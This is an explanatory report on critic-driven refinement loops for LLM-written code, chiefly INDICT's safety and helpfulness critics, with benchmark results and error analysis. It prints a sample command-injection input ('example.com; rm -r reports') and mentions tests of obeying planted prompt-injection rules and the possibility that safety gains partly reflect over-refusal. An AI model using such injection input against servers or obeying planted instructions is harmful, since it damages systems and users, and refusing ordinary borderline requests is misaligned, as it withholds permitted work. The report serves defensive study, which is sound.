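# Critic models and external tools in the iterative refinement of LLM-generated code

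## What a critique-and-revise loop does

A critique-and-revise loop is a procedure for improving code written by a language model. The model writes a program, a reviewer comments on it in words, and the model rewrites the program with the comments in its prompt. The model that writes the program is called the *actor*, and the reviewer is called the *critic*. The critic is usually also a language model, often the same one with a different prompt. A *round* is one critique and the revision that follows it.

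Language models, like programmers, often get a difficult function wrong at the first attempt. More training can help, but it requires examples that people have to write or label, whereas a critique-and-revise loop needs only prompts. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that repeatedly execute a program, diagnose its errors and update it without a person between the steps. Most early loops aimed only to produce working code. *INDICT* (Le, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added safety as a second aim, with a second critic for it.

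### The loop as an algorithm

Write x for the task, y for the code and c for the critique. These three make up the state of the loop.

```
y = actor(x)                     # draft
repeat at most n times:
    c = critic(x, y)             # review
    if c finds nothing to fix:   # stopping rule
        return y
    y = actor(x, y, c)           # revise
return y
```

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly the same loop, with one model in both roles. Its version also keeps every earlier draft and critique in the prompt, so the actor has a record of its past mistakes. The model's weights stay fixed, so a critique, whether true or false, affects the code only as text in the actor's prompt.

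The simplest rule for stopping the loop is a cap on rounds, which is four in Self-Refine and five in INDICT. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) also stops when the critique marks the output as correct and, in its question-answering experiments, when the answer stays the same through two corrections in a row. If the task comes with tests, the loop can end as soon as the code passes them.

The rule matters because a loop that keeps revising a correct program can break it. Gou and colleagues tested ChatGPT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solved by writing short programs. It solved 72.5% of them before any revision. The loop raised that to 78.2% when the model had to judge for itself which programs needed work, and to 83.9%, twice the gain, when it revised only the programs that an answer key showed to be wrong.

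### One round, worked through

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that takes a host name from a web form and reports whether that machine answers a ping, a short network message that asks for a reply. The actor drafts this:

```python
import subprocess

def host_is_up(host):
    result = subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True)
    return result.returncode == 0
```

The function works for non-malicious input, but `shell=True` sends the whole string to the operating system's command interpreter, where a semicolon ends one command and starts another. A visitor who types `example.com; rm -r reports` pings `example.com` and then deletes the `reports` folder on the server.

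MITRE's *CWE-78* is the entry for this fault, OS command injection, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list of common weaknesses in software and hardware. The entry's description, reproduced in the University of Bamberg's *CWE-78*, covers any program that builds an operating-system command from outside input without neutralising characters that could change the command. The entry gives web applications as an example of a dangerous setting, because attackers there have no direct access to the operating system and the weakness gives it to them. MITRE classifies CWE-78 at its "Base" level, meaning it is mostly independent of any one technology but detailed enough to support specific methods of detection and prevention.

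A safety critic, with the task and the draft in its prompt, might write the following: the host string reaches a shell, so pass the command as a list of arguments and drop `shell=True`; also reject any name that begins with a hyphen, because ping would treat it as an option. A helpfulness critic has other concerns. It might write that the function sets no time limit, so a silent host holds up the page, and that ping's messages end up in the server's own output. With both critiques in its prompt, the actor revises:

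```python
import re
import subprocess

HOST = re.compile(r"[A-Za-z0-9][A-Za-z0-9.-]*")

def host_is_up(host):
    if not HOST.fullmatch(host):
        raise ValueError("not a valid host name")
    try:
        result = subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host],
                                capture_output=True, timeout=5)
    except subprocess.TimeoutExpired:
        return False
    return result.returncode == 0
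```

The argument list provides most of the protection, because without a shell a semicolon is treated as part of the host name. The pattern on the fourth line deals with the hyphen. SiteShadow's *CWE-78 OS Command Injection*, a help page from the maker of a code scanner, recommends much the same two repairs, passing arguments in a list and using an allowlist wherever user input has to influence the command.

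The revision introduced a defect. Its pattern rejects IPv6 addresses because they contain colons, so some legitimate users now get an error. The helpfulness critic ought to catch this in a second round. A security critic alone would be unlikely to report it, so there is a practical reason to use both. Le and colleagues also chose a CWE-78 fault to illustrate INDICT.

### Two things called safety

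In the ping example, an innocent request led to dangerous code. A request can also be malicious even if the resulting code has no security weaknesses. The literature tends to use "safety" for both problems, and INDICT reports results on both under that name. *Code security* is whether the generated code is free of known weaknesses, such as those on the CWE list. Le and colleagues cite an earlier study of GitHub's Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, in which about 40% of the generated programs were vulnerable. *Non-compliance with harmful requests* is whether the model declines to help with a malicious task.

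Reading the code cannot settle whether a task is malicious. Le and colleagues take an example from Bhatt and colleagues, who noted in 2023 that the same encryption method can protect a personal file system or serve in a ransomware attack. A function that walks through a folder, encrypts each file under a key and deletes the original is a privacy tool when the owner runs it on their own laptop, but extortion when an attacker runs it on a stranger's machine and keeps the key. The two programs can be identical line for line, and both can be free of every weakness on the CWE list, since competent ransomware also needs sound encryption. They differ in whose files they encrypt and who holds the key, and neither fact appears in the function.

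A critic that judges malice must therefore read the request along with the code, and even the request may not make the purpose clear. Scores for refusal and code security can also diverge completely. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect refusal score but is useless, while ransomware with no security flaws would earn a perfect code security score even though the model should have refused to write it.

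### Where the critique comes from

A critique can come from the actor's own model, from a different model, or from evidence outside any model, such as a compiler's error message, a test result or a web page found by search. A critique that uses outside evidence is a *grounded critique*. Real systems mix these sources. For example, INDICT starts the actor and both critics from the same model and gives the critics web search and a code interpreter.

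A *static analyser*, a program that looks for faults in source code without running it, is another source of outside evidence. SiteShadow's scanner, for example, searches for calls that execute commands, flags those that user input can reach, and rates a shell string as riskier than an argument list. Because the code doesn't run, a hostile program can do no harm during the check. However, static analysers raise false alarms, which Ge and colleagues list among their known drawbacks. A rule as broad as SiteShadow's would presumably flag the repaired ping function too, since the user's text is still among the arguments.

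The systems that preceded INDICT differ mainly in their source of feedback. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a separate model. Borrowing terms from reinforcement learning, it called the model that writes the code the actor and trained a smaller network, the critic, to predict whether a program would hit a compile error, hit a runtime error, fail a test or pass. During training, the critic's scores determined how much the actor learned from each piece of its own code. After training, a second critic, which produced probabilities rather than written feedback, picked the most promising failed programs and passed them to a repair model with the type of error. With 770 million parameters, the system solved 2.69% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at the first attempt, compared with 1.82% for a fine-tuned model nearly eight times its size.

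Self-Refine needs no training. One off-the-shelf model drafts, criticises and revises, with a separate prompt for each step. The critique prompt asks for comments that name a concrete action and the part of the output to change. On a task of making slow programs faster, GPT-4 optimised 27.3% of programs in one pass and 36.0% with the loop. Madaan and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, which removes part of a system to measure its contribution. On the same task, ChatGPT scored 23.9% in a single pass, 24.8% when it revised without a critique, 26.0% with generic critiques ("Improve the efficiency of the code") and 27.5% with specific ones. Most of this modest gain therefore depended on the critique, but the scores don't show how a fresh attempt would have done.

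Madaan and colleagues also read 70 outputs by hand, half successes and half failures, from program optimisation and mathematics. In 33% of the failures the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6%, about two cases, came from an actor that mishandled good advice. The sample is small, and mathematics is a hard test, since ChatGPT's critique there was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Actors could also cope with some bad advice, as a third of the successes followed a critique that was partly wrong. Still, the failures suggest that these models could usually carry out a correction but failed because the critique did not supply a correct one.

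Three other systems from the spring of 2023 tried to base the critique on firmer evidence. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the critic's job in two. An evaluator scores the attempt, then a language model writes a short note on what went wrong, which stays in memory for the next try. For programming tasks, the evaluator is a set of up to six unit tests (small checks with a known right answer) that the model writes and an interpreter runs.

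Shinn and colleagues ran an ablation with GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust problems. The plain model solved 60% and the full system solved 68%. Removing the written notes lowered the full system's score to 60%, and removing the tests lowered it to 52%, below the plain model. They explain the second drop by saying that, without tests, the loop had no way to check whether a program was correct and kept making harmful edits. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the pattern is only suggestive.

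Tests that the model writes for itself are also only partly external evidence, because the interpreter really runs them but the tests themselves may be poor. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, the score dropped from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the quality of the tests. Among programs that passed all of the model's tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP.

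*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adds an explanation step to the loop. After each draft, the model describes its code in plain language and compares the description with the task, as in rubber duck debugging. If tests exist, the model also receives their results. The method improved accuracy by 2–3% on database queries, which had no tests, and by up to 12% on tasks with tests. In one variant, the model writes out line by line what the program would do when run. The result resembles an execution log, but it is the model's prediction and provides no outside evidence.

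CRITIC made tools central to the critique. The model queries a search engine or runs its program before it criticises its output, and the result goes into the critique. Gou and colleagues repeated most of their experiments without the tool. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's score for overlap with the right answer was 74.9 with search and 67.3 without. The tool made less difference for programs. On GSM8K, the interpreter added 1.2 points to ChatGPT's score. It made more difference for an older model, text-davinci-003, whose score rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and fell to 68.3% without it. On a second set of word problems, the older model lost 3.3 points with or without the tool. Gou and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested could reliably check its own work. Ge and colleagues, surveying the field at the end of 2025, still found that self-correction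 works mainly where reliable outside feedback is available. The code evaluations of all five of these early systems measured correctness, speed or readability, and none measured security.

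## How a safety critic and a helpfulness critic review code together

In INDICT (Internal Dialogues of Critiques), a safety critic and a helpfulness critic discuss each draft in writing, and the actor revises it from a summary of their exchange. Le and colleagues compared this design with twenty earlier methods. Only three aimed at both safety and helpfulness, and all three relied on fine-tuning (further training of the model).

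### The roles and their prompts

Le and colleagues used one model for the actor and both critics so that they could compare base models fairly. The three roles differ only in their *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the rest of the model's input. The design would also allow a stronger model to review a weaker one's code.

The safety critic is prompted to write a few sentences on whether the solution is "completely safe in every execution step" and free of harmful effects on computer systems or the physical world. This wording covers both code security and harmful requests. The helpfulness critic is prompted to assess whether the code is correct, meets every requirement of the task and would pass tests on unusual inputs. Each prompt also mentions the other critic and its priorities, and includes an instruction to put the critic's own criteria first.

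The prompts deliberately make each critic one-sided. The helpfulness prompt makes no exception for malicious requests, so a critic that follows it might criticize a ransomware program for skipping some files. Any objection to the task itself has to come from the safety critic. If that objection reaches the actor, the actor can refuse, because its output may be plain text instead of code.

The fourth role is the summariser, also a language model. Its prompt gives equal weight to performance and security, and instructs it to condense the discussion into a few sentences, judge whether the solution is both correct and secure, and keep as many of the critics' supporting facts as possible. The template that Le and colleagues print has a slot for the discussion but none for the task or the code, so the summariser must judge the program from the critics' comments.

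### What each model has in its prompt

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text before it. Le and colleagues define every role by such a distribution, so their equations in effect list what each model has in its prompt. The versions below keep the paper's numbering but use x for the task, y for the draft and c for a critique. ~ means "is drawn from" and the vertical bar means "given". The token at position t is c[t], and c[<t] is the critique's tokens before it.

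If each critic worked alone, the two reviews would be:

```
(1)  c_s[t] ~ p_σ( · | c_s[<t], x, y, P_s )     safety critic
(2)  c_h[t] ~ p_ω( · | c_h[<t], x, y, P_h )     helpfulness critic
```

Here σ and ω are the models that play the critics, and P_s and P_h are their system prompts. In words, each critic writes its review from the task, the draft and its own instructions, without access to the other review. The actor could revise the draft from either critique, but that would give one program revised for safety and another revised for helpfulness. Equations 3 and 4 turn the separate reviews into a dialogue:

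```
(3)  c_s,r[t] ~ p_σ( · | c_s,r[<t], x, y, P_s, I_1..r-1 )
(4)  c_h,r[t] ~ p_ω( · | c_h,r[<t], x, y, P_h, I_1..r-1 + c_s,r )
```

Here r numbers the exchanges between the critics, I is the record of past exchanges, and the plus sign joins two texts. The safety critic writes first, with the record in its prompt. The helpfulness critic receives the same record and the safety critic's new critique, so it can object to a security fix that would break a requirement. In the first exchange there is no record, so equation 3 reduces to equation 1.

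The record grows with every exchange, which makes each later prompt longer and more expensive. Le and colleagues considered keeping only the last few turns but chose to summarise the dialogue after each one. If f stands for the summariser, the summary after exchange r is S_r = f(I_1..r). The critics use it in place of the full record, and the actor receives the one from the last exchange, R:

```
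(5)  y'[t] ~ p_θ( · | y'[<t], x, y, S_R )
```

The actor, θ, writes the new program y' from the task, the current draft and the summary. Its prompt excludes the critiques themselves and, unlike Self-Refine's, older drafts. Using the summary saves computation, and in an ablation it gave better results than the full dialogue history. But the actor can't use any detail that the summariser leaves out. Equations 6 to 8 break a critic's turn into smaller steps so that the critic can query external tools.

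### Before and after the program runs

Most earlier loops that used execution ran the code first and criticised it afterwards. This is fine for a sorting function, but a dangerous program does its damage when it runs. Le and colleagues give the examples of deleting data directories and altering access to privileged accounts. Running the first draft of the ping function on the malicious host name would prove it has an injection flaw, but would also delete the `reports` folder.

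INDICT therefore reviews the code twice. *Preemptive feedback* comes before the code runs. At this stage the critics can search for information but have no code interpreter. The actor revises the draft, an executor runs the revised program, and the critics review it again with the results attached, such as an error message or the outcome of a unit test. This second review is the *post-hoc feedback*, and the actor revises once more:

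```
(9)  y''[t] ~ p_θ( · | y''[<t], x, y', S_R,post )

     where  S_r,post = f( S_1..R,pre + I_1..r,post )
```

In words, the actor writes the program y'' from the task, the version that has just run and a new summary. The new summary covers the dialogue from before the run as well as the exchange after it. (Le and colleagues print the last index as r − 1. With a single exchange, that would leave out the critique that the actor is supposed to use, so it is probably a slip.)

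The dialogue therefore persists across both stages. Suppose the safety critic asked for an argument list before the run, and the program then fails because the server has no ping command. The critics still have the reason for the argument list in their prompts, so they should be less likely to blame the list for the failure and ask to restore the shell string. However, a mistaken early objection could also carry over into every later review.

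Equation 9 has no separate input for the execution results, which enter through the critics' prompts. An error message therefore reaches the actor only if a critic mentions it and the summariser keeps it. If the error trace is long, the one line number that matters could easily be lost.

The preemptive review lowers the risk of running the code but doesn't remove it. The equations include no step that stops the executor from running the revised program if the safety critic still flags a problem. Le and colleagues suggest running the code interpreter in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the local system. A sandbox also protects against faults that both critics miss. For tasks outside programming, they drop the executor and the post-hoc stage and use more general prompts.

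### One task, nine model calls

In their conference slides, Le and colleagues give the example of a small Python function that builds a link to a picture on Gravatar, a service that attaches profile pictures to email addresses. The task requires hashing the address with MD5, putting the link's parameters into a standard form and returning the link. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, and MD5 is an old one with known weaknesses.

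The table shows this task going through one preemptive and one post-hoc round, without tools. The task and the proposal to replace MD5 come from Le and colleagues. The other comments and the error are invented for illustration.

| Call | Role | In the prompt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actor | Task | A draft that uses MD5 |
| 2 | Safety critic | Task, draft | MD5 is weak, so use SHA-256 |
| 3 | Helpfulness critic | Task, draft, safety critique | The task names MD5; the draft also leaves stray spaces in the address |
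| 4 | Summariser | Both critiques | A few sentences on both |
| 5 | Actor | Task, draft, summary | First revision |
| – | Executor, no model call | First revision | An error when the caller passes no parameters |
| 6 | Safety critic | Task, first revision, error, earlier summary | No new risk |
| 7 | Helpfulness critic | The same, plus the new safety critique | Treat missing parameters as an empty dictionary |
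| 8 | Summariser | Earlier summary, both new critiques | A few sentences on both stages |
| 9 | Actor | Task, first revision, new summary | Second revision |

The draft takes one call and each round takes four, so two rounds bring the total to nine. To use tools, a critic may need one call to write a search query and another to write an accompanying code snippet, so four critic turns can add eight calls and bring the total to 17. INDICT also uses GPT-3.5 as one of its sources of outside knowledge, and each question to it would be another call.

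Le and colleagues report that the safety critic supplied information about SHA-256, a stronger hash function, and the actor switched to it. This removed the use of a weak hash (CWE-328). The final program also checked its inputs and split the work into separate functions. They present it as both safer and more helpful.

The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because the task asked for MD5 by name. The new link works only if Gravatar accepts the new hash. The security benefit is also small, since the hash only identifies a picture, and anyone who can guess an email address can compute its hash with either function. A helpfulness critic working as intended would object to the change. The summariser's prompt can't resolve that conflict, because it describes a perfect solution as one that meets every requirement and violates no security standard, which is impossible if the standard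 forbids MD5.

### What the loop costs

Le and colleagues allowed up to five outer rounds per task, with one exchange between the critics in each. Every call produced a single sample of at most 2,048 tokens. The critics could debate for longer before each revision, but with limited computing resources, Le and colleagues had to choose between more exchanges and more revisions. They chose more revisions because these give the critics more varied programs to review.

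However, this choice gives the critics little chance to debate. Within a round, the safety critic writes one critique and the helpfulness critic writes one reply. The safety critic can't answer that reply until the next round, after the actor has rewritten the program. In the Gravatar task, the safety critic could respond to the objection that SHA-256 ignores the instructions only after the actor had picked one of the two hashes.

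Le and colleagues don't report the number of model calls, and the paper's description fits two readings. Without tools, a draft and five rounds of four calls come to 21. If each of the five outer rounds includes both a preemptive and a post-hoc review, the total is 41.

The INDICT paper reports that its method takes, on average, about three to four times as long as generating the code once with a single model. This is surprisingly low for a full run of five rounds, because the actor would write the whole program six times, even though the critiques and summaries are short. The figure fits a single round better, so a full run may well take longer than the reported average suggests.

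### Why two critics, and where they can fail

Le and colleagues argue that a single critic responsible for both safety and helpfulness would need elaborate prompts or special fine-tuning to keep it from favouring one of them. They suspect that this tendency comes from language model training, which doesn't always reward security and helpfulness equally. With two critics, neither has to balance both aims. In an ablation with GPT-4o-mini, a single critic with both aims did worse than the pair on both safety and helpfulness.

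Two independent critics would also avoid the difficulty, but the actor would then have to reconcile their advice. In Salesforce's plain-language account of the system, Le and colleagues explain that the dialogue is meant to produce feedback that balances safety and helpfulness. For example, if the safety critic had proposed the ping function's strict host-name pattern, the helpfulness critic could have objected before the actor wrote any code, rather than a round later.

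INDICT still has to balance safety and helpfulness, but it leaves this to the summariser, a single model instructed to weigh both equally, much like the single critic that the design was meant to avoid. The summariser's job is easier than that critic's because it compares two written arguments and doesn't need to find the faults itself. But a model that favours helpfulness as a critic could also favour it as a summariser.

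Because both critics are the same model, they have the same gaps in their knowledge. A second prompt can direct the model's attention to a fault it would recognise but might otherwise miss, but neither prompt will help if the model has never learned that a certain library call is unsafe.

Le and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The design depends on models that follow instructions well enough to stay in their roles, and on prompts that define safe and helpful code, which is hard to do. Their own definition leaves out social bias and offensive content, which can appear in comments or variable names. They also accept that the critics will sometimes miss the real fault. Tools and further rounds can help, but only if the search returns relevant results and the critic uses them well.

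The last limit is that INDICT needs more computation than a single generation. Le and colleagues concede this but consider it more affordable than fine-tuning, which requires training runs and code labelled by experts. However, a developer pays for fine-tuning once and for the loop's extra computation on every request, so fine-tuning could be cheaper for a busy coding assistant. Developers can also combine the two, as Le and colleagues did in one experiment.

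### Later critics that see different evidence

INDICT's critics have different aims but review nearly the same material. Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, instead give each critic different evidence. Their system writes web pages, where a fault such as a crowded menu is easy to see on the screen and hard to find in the code. One cycle has three steps:

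```
v  = V( x, R(y) )     visual critic: task and rendered page
c  = C( x, y, v )     code critic: task, code and visual critique
y' = I( x, y, c )     improver: task, code and combined critique
```

R is a program that opens the page in a browser and takes a screenshot. The visual critic, a model that accepts images, receives the screenshot and the user's request but no code. The code critic receives the code and the visual critique but no screenshot, and it translates the critique into changes to the code. The improver then rewrites the page. Sansford and colleagues separated the two critics because earlier work on reproducing charts had found that separate critics worked better than a single critic with both kinds of evidence.

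As in INDICT, the second critic reads the first one's review. The code critic is instructed to put the visual complaints ahead of problems with code quality. When a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, wrote the pages, a judge model's score for how well the visible page met the request rose by 16.8% over three cycles, while its score for code quality fell by 3.2%. Sansford and colleagues attribute the decline to the code critic's instructions, but those can't be the whole explanation, because code quality rose by more than 6% when two stronger models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote the pages.

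The visual critic was Claude 4.5 Sonnet in every experiment, so the small model received advice from a much stronger one, which INDICT's same-model rule excludes. The system also scores every version and returns the best, whereas INDICT's equations pass on the latest revision. Returning the best version protects the user from a late mistake, but it also inflates the system's reported results, because the same judge both selects and grades that version, which can win through a lucky score.

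The review cycles greatly increase token use. The small model used 2,571 tokens for a first draft and 45,808 after three cycles, about 18 times as many. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the writer, the count rose from 6,446 to 131,550, about 20 times as many.

*A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) bases the critique on verdicts from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and automatically tests submitted programs. GPT-4 or GPT-5 writes a solution in C++, and the system submits it. If the program fails, the critic receives the problem, the code and the verdict, such as a wrong answer or an exceeded time limit. If the site shows the failing test, the critic also receives the test's input, the expected output and the program's actual output. The critic is prompted to give targeted advice without fully rewriting the code, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely the next attempt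 is to pass.

The writer receives the verdict and the failing test directly, along with the critique, so it doesn't depend on a summary for information about errors. In A-ProS, which has no summariser, the writer and the critic each keep their full conversation about the problem for up to three revisions.

A-ProS uses three critic models: Codestral-2508, a coding model; Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model; and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Each works in a separate pipeline and doesn't receive the others' comments. The system therefore compares critics instead of combining them as INDICT does.

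Tabassum and colleagues trace how GPT-4 revised its code for one problem with two different critics. The task is to list every sum that a contiguous stretch of an array can have, when all but at most one of the numbers are 1 or −1. GPT-4's first programs failed the first test. The Llama critic recommended checking every stretch, which gives the right sums but takes too long on large arrays, and all three revisions exceeded the time limit. With DeepSeek-R1 as the critic, GPT-4 first exceeded the time limit too, then gave another wrong answer, and finally found a fast method that passed. A single problem can't establish which critic is better, but it shows that a critic can be right about the fault and still lead the model writing the code to an unsuitable algorithm.

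None of the A-ProS critics reviews security, and they all give only post-hoc feedback, after the code has run. A-ProS needs a preemptive stage less than a system that runs code on its user's machine, because its unreviewed programs run on Codeforces' servers, which are built to run untrusted code.

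## How safety and helpfulness are scored, and what the full loop gains

Le and colleagues scored INDICT with three automatic measures. A set of search rules checks code for known weaknesses. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judges whether an answer to a malicious request is harmless and which of two programs is more helpful. None of the measures involves running the code, so the results don't show how many programs work.

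### The three measures

The rules for code security come from CyberSecEval, a benchmark that Bhatt and colleagues released in 2023. They cover more than 180 insecure patterns linked to 50 CWE entries and run on two code-search tools, weggli and Semgrep. The rules and tools together form a static analyser, usually called the detector. A program counts as secure if no rule matches it, and the score is the percentage of programs that pass. In the ping example, a rule that searches for `shell=True` would flag the first draft and pass the revision, but it would also pass an empty function.

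Le and colleagues applied the detector to three sets of tasks. In *Autocomplete*, the model continues existing code, and in *Instruct*, it writes code from a description. These two sets have 1,916 tasks each. The third set is a sample of 500 tasks from CVS (Code Vulnerability and Security), which has a secure and an insecure reference solution for every task.

The second measure covers malicious requests. The largest set contains 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, based on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. GPT-3.5 checks each answer against a list of safety criteria, writing out its reasoning before it labels the answer benign or not. Refusals count as benign, as do replies too vague to help an attacker. Two smaller sets test whether a model will misuse a code interpreter (500 requests) and whether it will obey harmful rules planted in its prompt, such as an order to reveal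 a password (251 requests).

To score helpfulness, GPT-3.5 compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer to the same task. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which it prefers the tested model's answer, so 50% means the two are on a par. For CyberSecEval, the reference is the output of Llama2-7b-chat, a small Meta model; for CVS, it is the secure reference solution. To reduce bias, Le and colleagues hid the models' names, put the answers in random order and removed any text around the code so that a long explanation couldn't influence the result.

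They also kept the detector out of the refinement loop. A system whose critics received the detector's alerts could improve its score by clearing them, whether or not the code became safer. They were less strict with GPT-3.5, which the critics could query for knowledge and which also graded the results. The critics sent it only their own questions and code snippets, never the full task. This limits the leaking of test data, but any bias in GPT-3.5 toward a certain style of code could still affect both its advice and its grades.

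### Results with CommandR

The main test model was CommandR, which Cohere had tuned to use external tools. The table gives its scores, in percent, with and without the full loop.

| Measure | Test | CommandR alone | With INDICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Autocomplete | 78.4 | 87.2 |
| Secure code | Instruct | 68.2 | 81.0 |
| Secure code | CVS | 77.2 | 90.4 |
| Benign answers | Cyberattack requests | 19.8 | 72.8 |
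| Benign answers | Interpreter abuse | 24.2 | 84.4 |
| Benign answers | Prompt injection | 57.4 | 74.9 |
| Helpfulness win rate | Autocomplete | 49.7 | 67.2 |
| Helpfulness win rate | Instruct | 51.0 | 55.3 |
| Helpfulness win rate | CVS | 42.5 | 57.1 |

All nine scores rose. The security gains look larger when measured by the drop in failures. The share of flagged programs fell by about 40% on both Autocomplete and Instruct, and by 58% on CVS. Nearly one in five Instruct programs still had a flag after up to five rounds of review.

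The largest changes are in the answers to malicious requests. CommandR alone helped with four out of five cyberattack requests, and with the loop it helped with a little over one in four. The share of benign answers rose from 12% to 72% for requests about avoiding detection, and it rose from 11% to 70% for requests about spreading from one compromised machine to others. The Llama 3 models refused more often to begin with, so they had less room to improve and gained less. The direction of the change doesn't depend on GPT-3.5's judgement. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that goes beyond code and is judged by its own trained classifier, CommandR's average safety score rose from 23.6% to 51.5%.

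Le and colleagues don't report a matching test with harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a security tester asking for a port scanner, so some of the gain could come from refusing too much. The win rates are some evidence against this, since a model that refused ordinary programming tasks would lose most of its comparisons. But few ordinary tasks look like attacks, so a high win rate doesn't show much about how the model handles borderline requests.

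The helpfulness gains are uneven. On Autocomplete, CommandR with the loop had a higher win rate than GPT-4 in a single pass (67.2% against 60.0%). On Instruct, which is closer to how people ask a chatbot for code, GPT-4 scored 70.6% and CommandR with the loop scored 55.3%.

Le and colleagues also compared INDICT with seven other loops on a fifth of the CyberSecEval tasks, using GPT-4o-mini and up to three rounds of revision. They ran each of the other loops as published and again with added instructions to consider both security and helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 78.2% for safety, Reflexion with the added instructions scored 86.9%, and INDICT scored 90.9%. An older loop with a changed prompt therefore achieved about two thirds of INDICT's safety gain. INDICT had a wider lead in helpfulness, with a win rate of 81.4% over the plain model's output, compared with 70.9% for the best of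 the other loops.

### Where helpfulness fell

On the C++ tasks in CVS, the share of secure programs rose from 31% to 75%, but the win rate fell from 38% to 28%, meaning the judge preferred the reference solution more often after the loop than before it. Le and colleagues note this exception and one other, JavaScript on CyberSecEval. They seem to have meant Java, because in their detailed results Java's win rate on Instruct fell from 46.6% to 41.9%, while JavaScript's rose slightly.

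In both cases the win rate fell in the language with the largest security gain. On Instruct, the share of secure Java programs rose from 58.1% to 86.3%. Heavy security repairs may sometimes reduce helpfulness, for example by adding a check that rejects valid input, as the host-name pattern did in the ping function. But both Llama 3 models improved on security and helpfulness in the same C++ tasks, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The two drops may also be due to chance.

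### How much could be chance

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The *standard error* estimates the typical size of that variation. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n tasks, it is:

```
SE = sqrt( p × (1 − p) / n )
```

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. As a rule of thumb, a difference smaller than two standard errors could easily be due to chance. Le and colleagues report no error margins, so the estimates that follow are this report's own, calculated from their scores and sample sizes.

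If the 500 CVS tasks are split equally among five languages, 100 are in C++. The win rates of 38% and 28% then have standard errors of 4.9 and 4.5 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 6.6 points. The 10-point fall is therefore 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The fall for Java is about one standard error, assuming roughly 240 tasks per language. The C++ security gain of 44 points is about seven standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. The evidence that security improved in C++ is therefore much stronger than the evidence that helpfulness fell.

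The overall gains are also well beyond chance. On Autocomplete, secure code rose by 8.8 points, with a standard error of 1.2. The weakest case is the win rate on Instruct, which rose by 4.3 points with a standard error of 1.6.

Smaller differences matter in the ablations, for which Le and colleagues used a random fifth of the CyberSecEval tasks. That comes to about 766 coding tasks and 200 cyberattack requests. If the safety score is the plain average of the two parts, with scores p₁ and p₂, then:

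```
SE = 1/2 × sqrt( p₁ × (1 − p₁) / 766  +  p₂ × (1 − p₂) / 200 )
```

With both scores at 70%, the standard error is 1.8 points, most of it from the small set of attack requests. The unpaired difference between two versions of the system has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a gap of less than about 5 points between two ablation scores could be chance.

The true error is probably smaller, because both versions attempt the same tasks. With paired results, what matters is how many tasks each version wins that the other loses. If those counts are b and c, the standard error of the difference is:

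```
SE = sqrt( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n
```

Le and colleagues publish only totals, so b and c are unknown and the unpaired figure has to serve as a cautious substitute.

The weighting of the tasks is also unclear. CommandR without critics or tools has a safety score of 54.0% in one ablation and 63.0% in another. In the full benchmark results, averaging CommandR's scores on Autocomplete, Instruct and the attack requests gives 55.5%, while pooling all the tasks gives 62.2%. The two ablations may therefore use different averages, in which case their scores would not be directly comparable. With either average, the standard error at 70% would be about 1.5 points instead of 1.8.

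### How well the detector separates secure code from insecure code

Adding tasks reduces random error but doesn't correct systematic error in the measure. The detector can be checked directly on CVS, because each task has one reference solution labelled secure and one labelled insecure. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed.

| Language | Secure reference | Insecure reference | CommandR alone | With INDICT |
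|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 83 | 35 | 31 | 75 |
| C# | 93 | 63 | 90 | 100 |
| Java | 86 | 84 | 87 | 90 |
| JavaScript | 90 | 88 | 85 | 96 |
| PHP | 92 | 93 | 93 | 91 |
| All | 88.8 | 72.6 | 77.2 | 90.4 |

The detector separates secure from insecure reference code clearly in C++ and fairly well in C#. In Java and JavaScript their pass rates differ by two points, and in PHP the insecure code passes slightly more often than the secure code. If the labels are right, the detector missed 73% of the insecure programs. CommandR's results in Java, JavaScript and PHP are therefore very weak evidence about security. However, two thirds of INDICT's gain on CVS came from C++, where the detector works best.

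It is tempting to conclude that such a weak detector exaggerates INDICT's gains, but an error-prone measure usually does the opposite. Let v be the share of programs that are vulnerable. Let r be the detector's *recall*, the share of vulnerable programs that it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of secure programs that it flags. Then:

```
pass rate = 1 − r × v − f × (1 − v)
```

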